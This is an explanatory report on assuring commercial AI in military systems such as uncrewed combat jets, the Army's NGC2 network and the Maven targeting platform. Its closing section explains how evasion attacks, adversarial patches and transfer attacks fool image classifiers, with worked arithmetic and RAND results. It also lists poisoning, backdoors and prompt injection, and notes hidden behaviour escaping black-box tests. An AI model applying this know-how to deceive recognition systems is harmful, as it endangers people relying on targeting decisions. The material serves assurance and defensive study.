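# Commercial AI in military mission systems: reliability under attack and the means of assurance

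## What is a commercial AI component in a military system, and what would it mean to assure it?

Armed forces now buy much of their artificial intelligence from companies. A commercial AI component is a model, or a product built around one, that a company develops, owns, and sells or licenses to the military, with or without adaptation. It may label ships in camera images, summarise intercepted messages or fly an uncrewed aircraft. The company that makes, hosts or updates the component is the supplier. The armed force or agency that uses it is the operator, and is responsible for its effects. Assuring the component means building justified confidence that it will perform as claimed in its intended use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive for every defence project that includes AI. It acknowledges that the ministry needs such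 assurance about commercial vendors' technologies, and that many of the supporting tools are still in development.

### Models and mission systems

A model is a mathematical function whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates training from deployment. In training, developers typically supply examples with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a numerical measure of error. In deployment, the model applies those weights to unlabelled material. Whatever rule the model follows is spread across the weights and depends on the training examples, including their gaps. No programmer writes a rule such as "a long flat deck with pipes means a tanker". Language models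 generate text instead of picking a label as a classifier does, but they also get their weights from training, on far more material.

A mission system is the equipment and software that a military platform or headquarters uses to sense, identify, plan, communicate and aim. Definitions differ slightly. O'Reilly's *Mission Systems*, a chapter of an aircraft-engineering textbook, covers the navigation, communications, sensors and weapons that a mission requires, while QinetiQ's *Aircraft Mission Systems* excludes avionics and includes mission data and planning. Under either definition, the process is much the same. Sensors collect signals, computers turn them into information, and the crew, sometimes with analysts on the ground, decides what to do, which may include releasing a weapon. An error early in this process can affect that decision.

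A purchased AI model is one of many parts in a military system. A contractor, which the defence publisher Janes calls the mission system integrator, combines the mission electronics into a single suite. To make such parts easier to exchange, the US Air Force published two technical standards in July 2026 that separate mission software from safety-critical flight systems. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, programmes can now "instantly swap in" products from different companies. Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, cites a magazine report that one uncrewed aircraft switched between two suppliers' autonomy software during a single flight.

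Standards of this sort govern a part's interfaces but not its internal design. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Open Mission Systems (OMS) in a Nutshell* explains that Open Mission Systems, one of their forerunners, requires a supplier to disclose only the part's external interfaces and the resources it needs. The guide also states that the standard does not guarantee "plug and play" and uses the term "Plug and Talk" instead. A compliant replacement exchanges messages properly with the rest of the aircraft, but compliance is not evidence that the messages are true.

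In an entirely invented example, a navy buys a ship-recognition model from a company and installs it on a maritime patrol aircraft. When the aircraft's camera photographs a vessel, the model returns a label such as tanker, trawler or frigate, which appears on the crew's display. The supplier claims that the model misidentifies fewer than 1 ship in 1,000. The claim covers a stated range of conditions, called the operating envelope: daylight, a distance of at most 15 kilometres, waves no higher than 2.5 metres and ships at least 50 metres long.

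The figure's value to the navy depends partly on how much of the system the test covers. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, sorts AI into an element, such as a target detector; an independent system, which combines elements with other components for a defined problem; and a joint cognitive system, in which people and machine do together what neither could do alone. The ship model alone is an element, and testers can feed it photographs in a laboratory. Once the crew acts on its labels, someone also has to find out whether a tired observer at the end of a ten-hour patrol questions a wrong label or repeats it over the radio. The aircraft may also be decades older than the model. The committee expected such hybrids, with AI "bolted on" to some systems and "baked-in" to others,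 all working at once and affecting one another.

### Why the operator cannot look inside

People call such a component a black box, and they may mean any of three things by it.

They may mean that the supplier keeps the model's inner workings secret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews the risks that companies run when they give outside evaluators deeper access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, learn how to get round a model's safeguards, or work out its size from the probabilities attached to its outputs, and supervising the visit takes staff time. Those evaluators look for dangerous capabilities and do not assess patrol aircraft, but a navy that asked for the weights of its ship model could expect the same objections. Companies and evaluators can at least negotiate over secrecy, using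 non-disclosure agreements and interfaces that let inspectors run analyses on the weights without being able to copy them.

Negotiation cannot make a large model readable, because nobody, including the supplier, can work out its behaviour from its weights. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of the most advanced models cannot interpret the internal mechanisms, so they rely mainly on observing how a model responds to selected inputs. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, adds that small changes to an input may produce chaotic changes in the output, and that typically no formal theory guarantees the behaviour. An engineer with the source code of a conventional program can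 usually trace how it reached a result, but she could match hardly any of the ship model's millions of weights to a bow or a mast.

Another possible problem is that the model runs on computers the operator does not control, or receives updates from them. The navy then cannot be sure that the model that passed its trials in March is the one labelling ships in June. Charnock and colleagues consider continued access to one stable version important because outsiders cannot repeat an evaluation without it. A fixed copy aboard the aircraft would remove this doubt, but it would not receive the supplier's later corrections.

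These problems have different remedies, so a purchase can solve one and leave the others. If the supplier hands over the weights, secrecy is no longer a problem, and if the navy runs its own copy, neither is location. The weights would still be just as hard to interpret.

### Levels of access

The operator's level of access to the component determines which checks the operator can run. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) matches auditing techniques to levels of access. The table applies this scheme to what a military buyer might receive. Each row also includes the checks in the rows above it.

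| What the operator has | Checks it can run | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Score the model on test sets; search by hand or by program for inputs that cause errors | The causes of an error; the model apart from its input and output filters |
| A hosted copy | Read logs, standing instructions, consulted documents and tool calls; use output probabilities, where the supplier provides them, to guide the search for errors | Weights, internal computations, training data |
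| The weights | Compute the most damaging inputs directly; study internal activity; retrain the model to bring out dormant behaviour; keep a fixed version | The origin of what the model learned |
| The weights and the training data | Look for gaps, wrong labels and planted examples; check whether test material was already in the training set | Certainty about inputs that nobody has tried |

The hosted copy corresponds to the position of a business that runs another company's model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this grey-box access, in which the business holds the logs and prompts and the supplier holds the weights and training data. Training data has its own row because sources disagree about whether white-box access includes it. *AI Forensics* includes it, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that white-box access typically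 does not. Casper and colleagues instead class training data as "outside-the-box" access, together with documentation and source code. A contract that promises white-box access without defining it may therefore deliver less than the buyer expects.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* presents black-box access, the first row, as the minimum any auditor should have, because anybody can repeat the queries, they work whatever is inside the model, and the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. That guarantee covers only the inputs the auditor tried, and only if the fielded version is the one tested. Queries are therefore a poor way to find the rare input on which a component fails badly. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including deliberate deceptions and hidden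 behaviour. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

The length of an evaluation matters as well as the depth of access. Charnock and colleagues treat them as separate dimensions, and mention that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A navy that had the weights of its ship model for four days might not learn more about it than one that could only query the model for a year.

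### Claim, evidence and argument

Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that an AI system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The definition allows acceptable risks, and they insist that nobody can show a system to be free of risk. The grounds for confidence are set out in an assurance case, which Richard and colleagues divide into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable, and the evidence is what people have observed of the system. The argument gives the reasons why observations made under one set of conditions support a claim about the system in service. For the patrol aircraft, the claim is the figure of 1 in 1,000, and the evidence might be a sea trial with a list of the model's errors. The argument would then need to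 include reasons why a trial last summer is relevant to a patrol next winter.

Most of the difficulty in assurance lies in arguing that test evidence applies to operational use. Richard and colleagues point out that evidence comes from a particular test article, set of conditions, sample and set of measures, each of which has to correspond to operational reality. Was the version tested the one now aboard? Did the trial take place in northern waters, when the aircraft patrols the tropics? Did the sample include the small coastal tankers that make up most of the local traffic? Did the scorers count "destroyer" for "frigate" as an error, or only "warship" for "merchant ship"? A programme office can have extensive test results without answering any of these questions. Richard and colleagues call this the appearance of assurance, and it is their chief concern. They write about AI agents, which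 choose their own tools and accumulate memory, so test evidence corresponds less closely to operational use than it does for a fixed classifier, but the four questions apply to both.

Testing, evaluation and the decision to field are separate jobs. Testing produces data, such as the 5 wrong labels among 4,000 ships in the invented trial. Evaluation judges the data against a stated criterion, and 5 in 4,000 is 1.25 in 1,000, above the limit the supplier claimed. An authority, typically outside the test organisation, then weighs that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule to decide whether to field the model. The authority might reasonably accept the model anyway if human observers do worse; the National Academies committee expected users to compare AI with the performance of the system before AI was introduced. The authority might also reject a model that met the claim if its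 few errors were hospital ships labelled as warships.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes two kinds of testing in the US Air Force. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification and contract. Operational testing checks whether representative crews can accomplish the mission with it under realistic conditions. Aircraft go through the two in sequence and then enter service. The committee concluded that this sequence does not work for AI, because deployed models will certainly encounter conditions absent from their training data, and developers must keep retraining and retesting them.

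### Why an opponent differs from bad luck

A reliability figure is an average. If a condition c occurs with probability p(c), and the model errs at the rate e(c) under that condition, the overall error rate is the sum of p(c) × e(c) over all conditions. Suppose that of every 10,000 ships the patrol aircraft meets, 9,995 look ordinary, and the model gets 1 in 2,000 of those wrong. The other 5 happen to carry a deck pattern that misleads it nine times in ten. The model is expected to make about 5 errors on the ordinary ships and 4.5 on the patterned ones, or 0.95 per 1,000 overall, so the supplier's claim is true. But an opponent who discovers the pattern can paint it on every ship he wants to hide. The relevant error rate for those ships is the highest e(c) he can bring about, here 9 in 10, which can't be inferred from the average.

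The paint does not take the ship outside the operating envelope, because it is still daylight, the ship is long enough and near enough, and the sea is calm. The supplier could keep the claim true by excluding ships that someone has altered to deceive the model, but then the crew could not tell when they had left the envelope, as they can with fog.

Engineers therefore need a threat model, a statement of what the opponent knows, can reach and wants. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by knowledge, from the white-box attacker, who knows the training data and the model's design, to the black-box attacker, who can at most send queries. Testers assume a white-box attacker mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case, but for commercial AI the assumption is more realistic than it sounds. An opponent may be able to buy a product on general sale, and if the weights leak or the supplier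 publishes them, the opponent can examine the inside of a model that the operator can only query. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by goal, which may be to disrupt the service, make it give wrong answers or extract information from it.

The main families of attack are these:

- An evasion attack alters what a model perceives at the time of use so that it gives a wrong answer.
- Poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns or which it later consults.
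- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Prompt injection is text, placed in material that a language model reads, which the model treats as an instruction.
- Model extraction recovers information about a model's weights or design, typically through queries.
- A supply-chain attack tampers with a model or its software before delivery.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those behind much of modern cryptography. They add that developers adopt most defences against these attacks because they appear to work, so a newly discovered attack may defeat them. Dividing inspection among specialist teams can also leave attacks untested. Kapusta and colleagues describe a penetration-testing team that looks for familiar software flaws but never tries a manipulated input, and a safety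 board that confirms a robot's mechanical reliability without asking whether such an input could cause a dangerous manoeuvre. Each finds the system acceptable within its own remit. On the patrol aircraft, two such teams could both approve the ship model without testing it against a painted deck.

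## Where is commercial AI already built into aircraft, ships, networks and intelligence systems?

The invented patrol aircraft has real counterparts, and several do more than label ships. One company says its software flew a group of uncrewed US combat jets in formation in October 2026. Chatbots first sold to the public now draft documents for Pentagon staff, and related models helped select targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Armed forces and suppliers announce contract values, first flights and user numbers. They seldom publish error rates, so outsiders can usually learn that a system worked on a particular day but not how often it fails.

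### Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take risks that pilots would otherwise face. In June 2026 the service ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. It bought the software that flies the mission under separate contracts, which officials call "software sold separately" in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), six companies won places in a six-year pool. Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI immediately started the first of two six-month competitive rounds, and the service plans to name a primary software supplier by summer 2027. Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase,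 said in late September 2026 that the choice was getting close, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

Shield AI (2026) describes its Hivemind product as software that takes over the role of a human pilot or operator. The company says that Hivemind can do more than follow a planned route like a traditional autopilot. It can also avoid or engage moving obstacles, coordinate tactics with other aircraft and respond to unexpected conditions. A person sets the goal, and the software decides how to fly the aircraft to achieve it. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes an example from October 2026, in which an F-22 pilot sent broad tactical orders to one YFQ-44A, whose onboard software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

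Shield AI claims that flight for Hivemind. It also claims another first within three weeks, in which several CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. The company did not specify the number or model of aircraft involved, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which relays a Defense News report. Collins has a rival product, Sidekick. In February 2026, Collins and General Atomics reported that Sidekick, aboard a YFQ-42A, had followed an operator's commands for more than four hours.

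The Air Force controls this software mostly through commercial arrangements. It owns the reference architecture, the set of common interfaces that lets it move a supplier's software from one aircraft type to another. Military Times reports that it also pays the full licence fee only if the software gives it a useful combat capability. These arrangements help once someone has noticed that a product is poor, but they don't let the Air Force inspect the software behind the interface. A flaw that appears only under attack might not show up in the flights used to decide the fee.

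Software updates will add to the difficulty. Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News. Someone would then have to argue, before the second flight, that evidence from the first still applied to the updated software.

Both prototypes have now fired a missile. On 15 July 2026 a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's Lattice software received the target data and a human operator then authorised the strike, according to *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (Primary Ignition, 2026), an article for investors that draws on the defence press. The Air Force says that only a human can release a weapon. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports a similar shot by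 the other prototype, this time from an internal weapons bay. Because a digital target exists only as data, the shots tested the launch and the chain of authorisation but provide little evidence of whether the software can tell a fighter from an airliner. If it could not, the human would be approving a shot based on a false track.

The programme also lost a YFQ-42A, which crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. General Atomics traced the cause to an autopilot calculation involving weight and centre of gravity, according to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. The company's president said that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. An autopilot keeps the aircraft stable, while mission autonomy software decides where it should go. The company did not blame the mission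 software, so the crash is poor evidence about AI. It is more useful as evidence about who investigates, since the public explanation came from the firm that built the faulty part. Flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes.

Sweden has tried an AI pilot in a crewed fighter. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Saab Gripen E on three flights over the Baltic. It manoeuvred the aircraft through mock combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D, according to Saab. The Gripen's design keeps flight-critical software apart from mission software, which made it easier to load Centaur without disturbing the rest. A bad output would mean a poor manoeuvre or a mistaken cue to fire, and a safety pilot sat in the cockpit ready to take back control. Three flights are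 too few to estimate how often such errors would happen. An agent that failed on half its flights, independently each time, would still complete three in a row without failure one time in eight.

In July 2025 Auterion, a US-German company, announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits for small drones under a Pentagon contract. Each kit is a small computer that uses the drone's camera to stay locked on a target the pilot has picked, so that the attack can continue after jamming cuts the radio link. Losing the link also removes the human check. If the software shifts its lock from a truck to the house behind it, the pilot may be unable to call the drone off.

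### Ships

The US Navy has bought small uncrewed boats from BlackSea Technologies and Saronic. The autonomy software that steers such boats can come from a different company than the hull, and L3Harris and Anduril have both supplied it.

The best-documented accounts of the boats' failures come from press reports. In August 2025, Reuters reported, partly from videos, that a boat had stalled during a Navy test off California the month before. While officials were trying to fix the software fault, a second boat struck the stalled boat's side, rode up over its deck and dropped back into the water. One of the boats was made by BlackSea and the other by Saronic. In a separate test some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water.

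An unnamed person familiar with the tests told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failure and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. If that is right, the fault lay in the interface between two suppliers' products, each of which could have passed its own tests. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which said it stood behind the safety and capability of its software.

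The Wall Street Journal described another case in November 2025. During a Navy exercise off California that May, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Anduril's Lattice rejected their commands and, as a safety measure, stopped and idled. Sailors who took part warned in a report of a possible loss of life. Anduril answered that failures in testing are a normal part of development, which is fair for a prototype. Stopping is safer than running out of control, but a stopped boat is an obstacle in a moving formation, as the July collision showed, and would be an easy target in wartime.

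An operator on shore or on a nearby ship can send such a boat orders and steer it remotely, but only while the link works and the software accepts the commands. In these tests the control software sometimes failed, and none of the reported accidents involved an enemy.

### Army networks

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's replacement for the separate systems it uses to manage artillery fire, logistics and airspace. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) describes it as connected hardware and software built on Lattice. Anduril built the prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. Palantir, Raft and Striveworks have helped build the common data layer, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026), and other companies add applications on top.

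The data layer makes the system useful. A drone reports a vehicle's position once, and the artillery, supply and airspace applications can all use the report without a separate connection to the drone. Errors spread the same way. If a model marks a friendly vehicle as hostile, the mistake may appear on several screens, and a commander could take the agreement between them for confirmation. Artillery might then fire on friendly troops, or a helicopter might be routed through artillery fire.

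In October 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Army memo about the prototype, dated 5 September. In it Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, called the system a "black box" and wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". He wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and no logs recorded what they did there. Some applications from other companies had not gone through the Army's security assessment. One of them had 25 severe flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws awaiting assessment. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

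"Black box" has a more ordinary meaning here than it does for a neural network. Chiulli complained about problems that the Army and its suppliers could fix, since engineers know how to restrict access, keep logs and review code. The Army replied that they were fixing them. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer, said that the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing security weaknesses. Anduril called the report an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

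These replies do not contradict the memo. A prototype could have had all the listed faults in early September and far fewer a month later. Palantir answered only for its own platform, while the counted flaws were in other companies' applications. But the replies came from interested parties, without a published reassessment that an outsider could compare with the original.

The Army has since pressed ahead with NGC2. In May 2026 Anduril deployed it at Fort Carson and Piñon Canyon in Colorado, with over 2,500 devices and 40 applications, under simulated cyber and electromagnetic attack, Military Times reports. In July some 10,000 participants used it in a ten-day exercise in the California desert against a dedicated opposing force. Afterwards the Army declared the system ready to scale, but Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called it "functional but not optimized",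 according to Terrill (2026), in *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*. Neither announcement gives the number of simulated intrusions that succeeded or the time defenders took to notice them, figures that would bear directly on the main concern in the memo.

On 30 September the Army gave Anduril a five-year contract worth up to $1.8 billion, starting with $162.8 million to extend the data layer to I Corps, its headquarters for the Indo-Pacific. Anduril expects to finish that rollout by the end of 2027, according to Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army’s I Corps*. In October the Army awarded nine companies a further $93.6 million for applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). More than 60 companies already contribute (Quinn, 2026, *Army Eyes Broad NGC2 Rollout After Successful Prototype Campaign*).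 This gives the Army a wide choice of tools but also a great deal of third-party code to review, and the flaws counted in the memo were in third-party code.

Dan Driscoll, then Secretary of the Army, said the biggest risk to national defence was "not moving fast enough". An authority that takes this view may knowingly field a system with open security questions. That can be reasonable in a dangerous period, but the questions remain open.

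### Intelligence and command

Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for finding and managing targets with AI. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by applying image recognition to drone video. Palantir supplies the platform. Recognition models search satellite pictures, video and radar images and mark possible targets with yellow boxes, while blue boxes mark friendly forces and places on the no-strike list. Users approve or reject each target, rank the targets and send them to the units that will fire. By 2024 the version at US Central Command combined 179 data sources. Palantir keeps the rights to its core platform and the government owns the logic it has configured on top, so the operator can change the workflow but not the platform itself.

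Maven is one of the few systems here with a published accuracy figure, though an old one. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Its developers have surely improved the models since then, but the drop in snow shows how badly the 60% average would mislead a unit about to fight in winter.

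The Washington Post reported that Maven, then using Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested and prioritised targets in the war with Iran, where US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to court filings made public in June 2026, a government version of the language model Grok also worked within Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that Maven supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or one target about every three minutes. Many teams work in parallel, so this rate does not measure how long anyone spent on a single target. It also does not measure how many targets the system identified correctly. Identification errors can kill civilians or leave a missile launcher untouched.

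Allies are buying the same product. NATO acquired a version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025 for its operational command. In September 2025 the British government announced a partnership with Palantir on decision-making and targeting, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. A weakness in Palantir's platform could therefore affect several armed forces at once.

GenAI.mil has many more users but supports lower-stakes work. The Pentagon opened this portal in December 2025 to give more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military edition of ChatGPT is for unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy,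 logistics and administration. Users can upload files and build customised assistants, but the underlying model remains the supplier's.

*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before its approval. All three products hold an Impact Level 5 rating, which allows an environment to store and process sensitive unclassified data. The rating covers the protection of that data, not the accuracy of the products' answers. Most wrong answers on GenAI.mil will waste a few hours of someone's time. A mistaken quantity in a supply plan could do more harm, particularly if the next reader doesn't know that a model wrote it. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used the portal. The Pentagon cites that number as a sign of success, though it only shows demand.

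Commercial models are also moving onto classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their products on its networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The stated aims are to combine data, improve situational awareness and support decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Anthropic was absent because of a dispute over limits on military use. The operator's access may differ a good deal between agreements, because the companies offer different products. Amazon and Microsoft run large cloud services, while Nvidia makes chips but also publishes the weights of some of its language models, which a buyer could run and examine for itself.

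So far, models on classified networks have read secret documents only to answer questions. The Pentagon is now discussing whether to let companies train models on such material, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays an MIT Technology Review report based on one US defence official. Training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the company's model. The department would keep ownership of the data, and only company staff with a security clearance would see it, in rare cases. Officials first want to measure how well models do with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

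Unlike reading, training changes a model's weights. An administrator can withdraw a document that a model only consults, but once a model has been trained on a surveillance report, nobody can cleanly remove the report from the weights. A user without the right clearance might then extract parts of it from the model. But training would also give the armed forces models adapted to their equipment and vocabulary, and they would know more about what went into at least the last stage of training.

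The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also included Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. An agent's early mistake may shape many later steps before anyone sees a result, whereas an analyst who asks a chatbot a single question can check the answer.

China's armed forces also draw on commercial models. In October 2025, Reuters reported, based on procurement records, patents and research papers, that Chinese military researchers and companies were building on the language models of DeepSeek, a private Chinese firm. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a support vehicle that used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. These are developers'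 claims, and a patent or tender is weak evidence that a unit in the field has the product. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so both Chinese operators and their opponents can obtain them.

### The systems compared

The table gives the latest status in public reports. For the boats, the Gripen and the Ukrainian kits, these date from 2025.

| System | What the supplier provides | What the operator can see or change | What a wrong output could cause | Record and status |
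|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA mission autonomy (Anduril, Collins, Shield AI) | Licensed software that turns orders into flight and tactics | Interfaces and choice of supplier; a human authorises weapons | A badly placed aircraft; a false target put up for approval | Successful demonstrations, no public error rates; primary supplier due by summer 2027 |
| Centaur on the Gripen E (Helsing) | An AI agent that manoeuvres and gives the cue to fire | A pilot aboard can take over | A poor manoeuvre or a mistaken shot | Three test flights in 2025 |
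| Guidance kits in Ukraine (Auterion) | A small computer that holds a drone on its target | The pilot picks the target, then may lose contact | A strike on the wrong object | Contract for 33,000 kits in 2025 |
| Uncrewed boats (BlackSea, Saronic; software also from L3Harris and Anduril) | Hulls and steering software, sometimes from different firms | Orders and remote steering, while the link and software work | Collision, injury, a stranded boat | Collision, capsizing and mass stoppage in 2025 tests |
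| NGC2 (Anduril, Palantir and others) | A shared data layer and applications | In the 2025 prototype, no adequate logs or access controls; the Army says it acted on the faults | An error or intruder that reaches many units | "Ready to scale" in August 2026; I Corps by the end of 2027 |
| Maven Smart System (Palantir) | A platform for finding and managing targets, with models from several firms | Workflow and approval of targets; Palantir owns the core | A strike on the wrong people; a missed threat | About 60% on tanks in a 2024 report; wartime use in 2026 |
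| GenAI.mil (Google, OpenAI, Starshield AI) | Hosted language models for unclassified work | Prompts, files and customised assistants | Faulty documents and plans | Over 1.3 million users by May 2026 |
| Models on classified networks (seven companies) | Language models, cloud services and chips | Varies by product; published weights allow the most | Flawed intelligence or advice to commanders | Agreements in May 2026; training on secret data under discussion |

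## How can an enemy deceive AI that interprets sensor data?

An enemy can mislead a recognition model without breaking into its computers, because he controls much of what its sensors record. Such an evasion attack could make the invented patrol aircraft label a frigate as a tanker, or keep Maven from drawing a yellow box around a missile launcher. Researchers have known for more than a decade that these attacks work on digital images. It is much less certain how well they work on a painted hull seen from a moving aircraft, or whether an enemy would use them when a camouflage net might be enough.

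### How a small change produces a wrong label

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the border between two regions is a decision boundary. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, by a limited amount, so that it crosses the boundary. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) defines this formally for a model T and an image x that T classifies correctly. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if T(x′) ≠ T(x) and no pixel has changed by more than a fixed limit δ, which roughly measures how visible the change is. In a targeted attack, T(x′) must also be one particular wrong label, such as "tanker".

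A simple model shows why small changes to an image can be enough to deceive an AI. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. A score above zero means "warship". An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 10,000 of them lower it by 1. A frigate that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the model no longer calls it a warship. Few people would notice the changes, each of which is less than three steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

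Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. The aligned change moves it 100 times as far. A tester who adds random noise to the pictures could therefore conclude that the model is very stable and miss the weakness. The advantage of alignment grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so higher-resolution cameras give the attacker a larger advantage.

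An attacker can change only a small part of the image. In the same model, turning 200 mid-grey pixels (2% of the image) black or white changes each by 0.5 and also moves the score by 200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1. An adversarial patch works this way. It is a small, usually garish pattern, visible to anyone but with a disproportionate effect on the model.

Real image models have many layers, and no pixel has a single fixed weight. But anyone who has the model's weights can calculate how strongly the score responds to each pixel of a given image. These sensitivities, called the gradient, replace the pixel weights in the simple example.

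### Why secret weights give little protection

Even if the supplier never releases the ship model's weights, an enemy can train a substitute model for the same task, design an attack against it and try that attack on the real model. An attack transfers if it fools both models. This can happen because models that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features, and so have similar decision boundaries.

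RAND, a US research organisation, measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less about the target. For *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. The classifier labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it digitally five times, each time with different knowledge of the classifier.

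| What the attacker had | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The weights, and so the design | 8% |
| The training data and the design, but not the weights | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Even the least informed attacker left the model nearly useless, since random guessing would score about 10%. When that attacker's substitute model was trained on heavily blurred pictures, to imitate an enemy with different sensors, the target model's accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. Secrecy reduced the loss of accuracy by only ten or twelve percentage points, out of more than fifty.

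Zhang and colleagues warn that these figures come from a simple model and will vary from case to case. A large commercial model trained on private satellite images might be harder to imitate. Chistyakova and Pautov note that an attack calculated from one model's gradients often transfers only modestly to other models, because it fits the first model too closely. They also note that transfer methods offer no guarantee of success.

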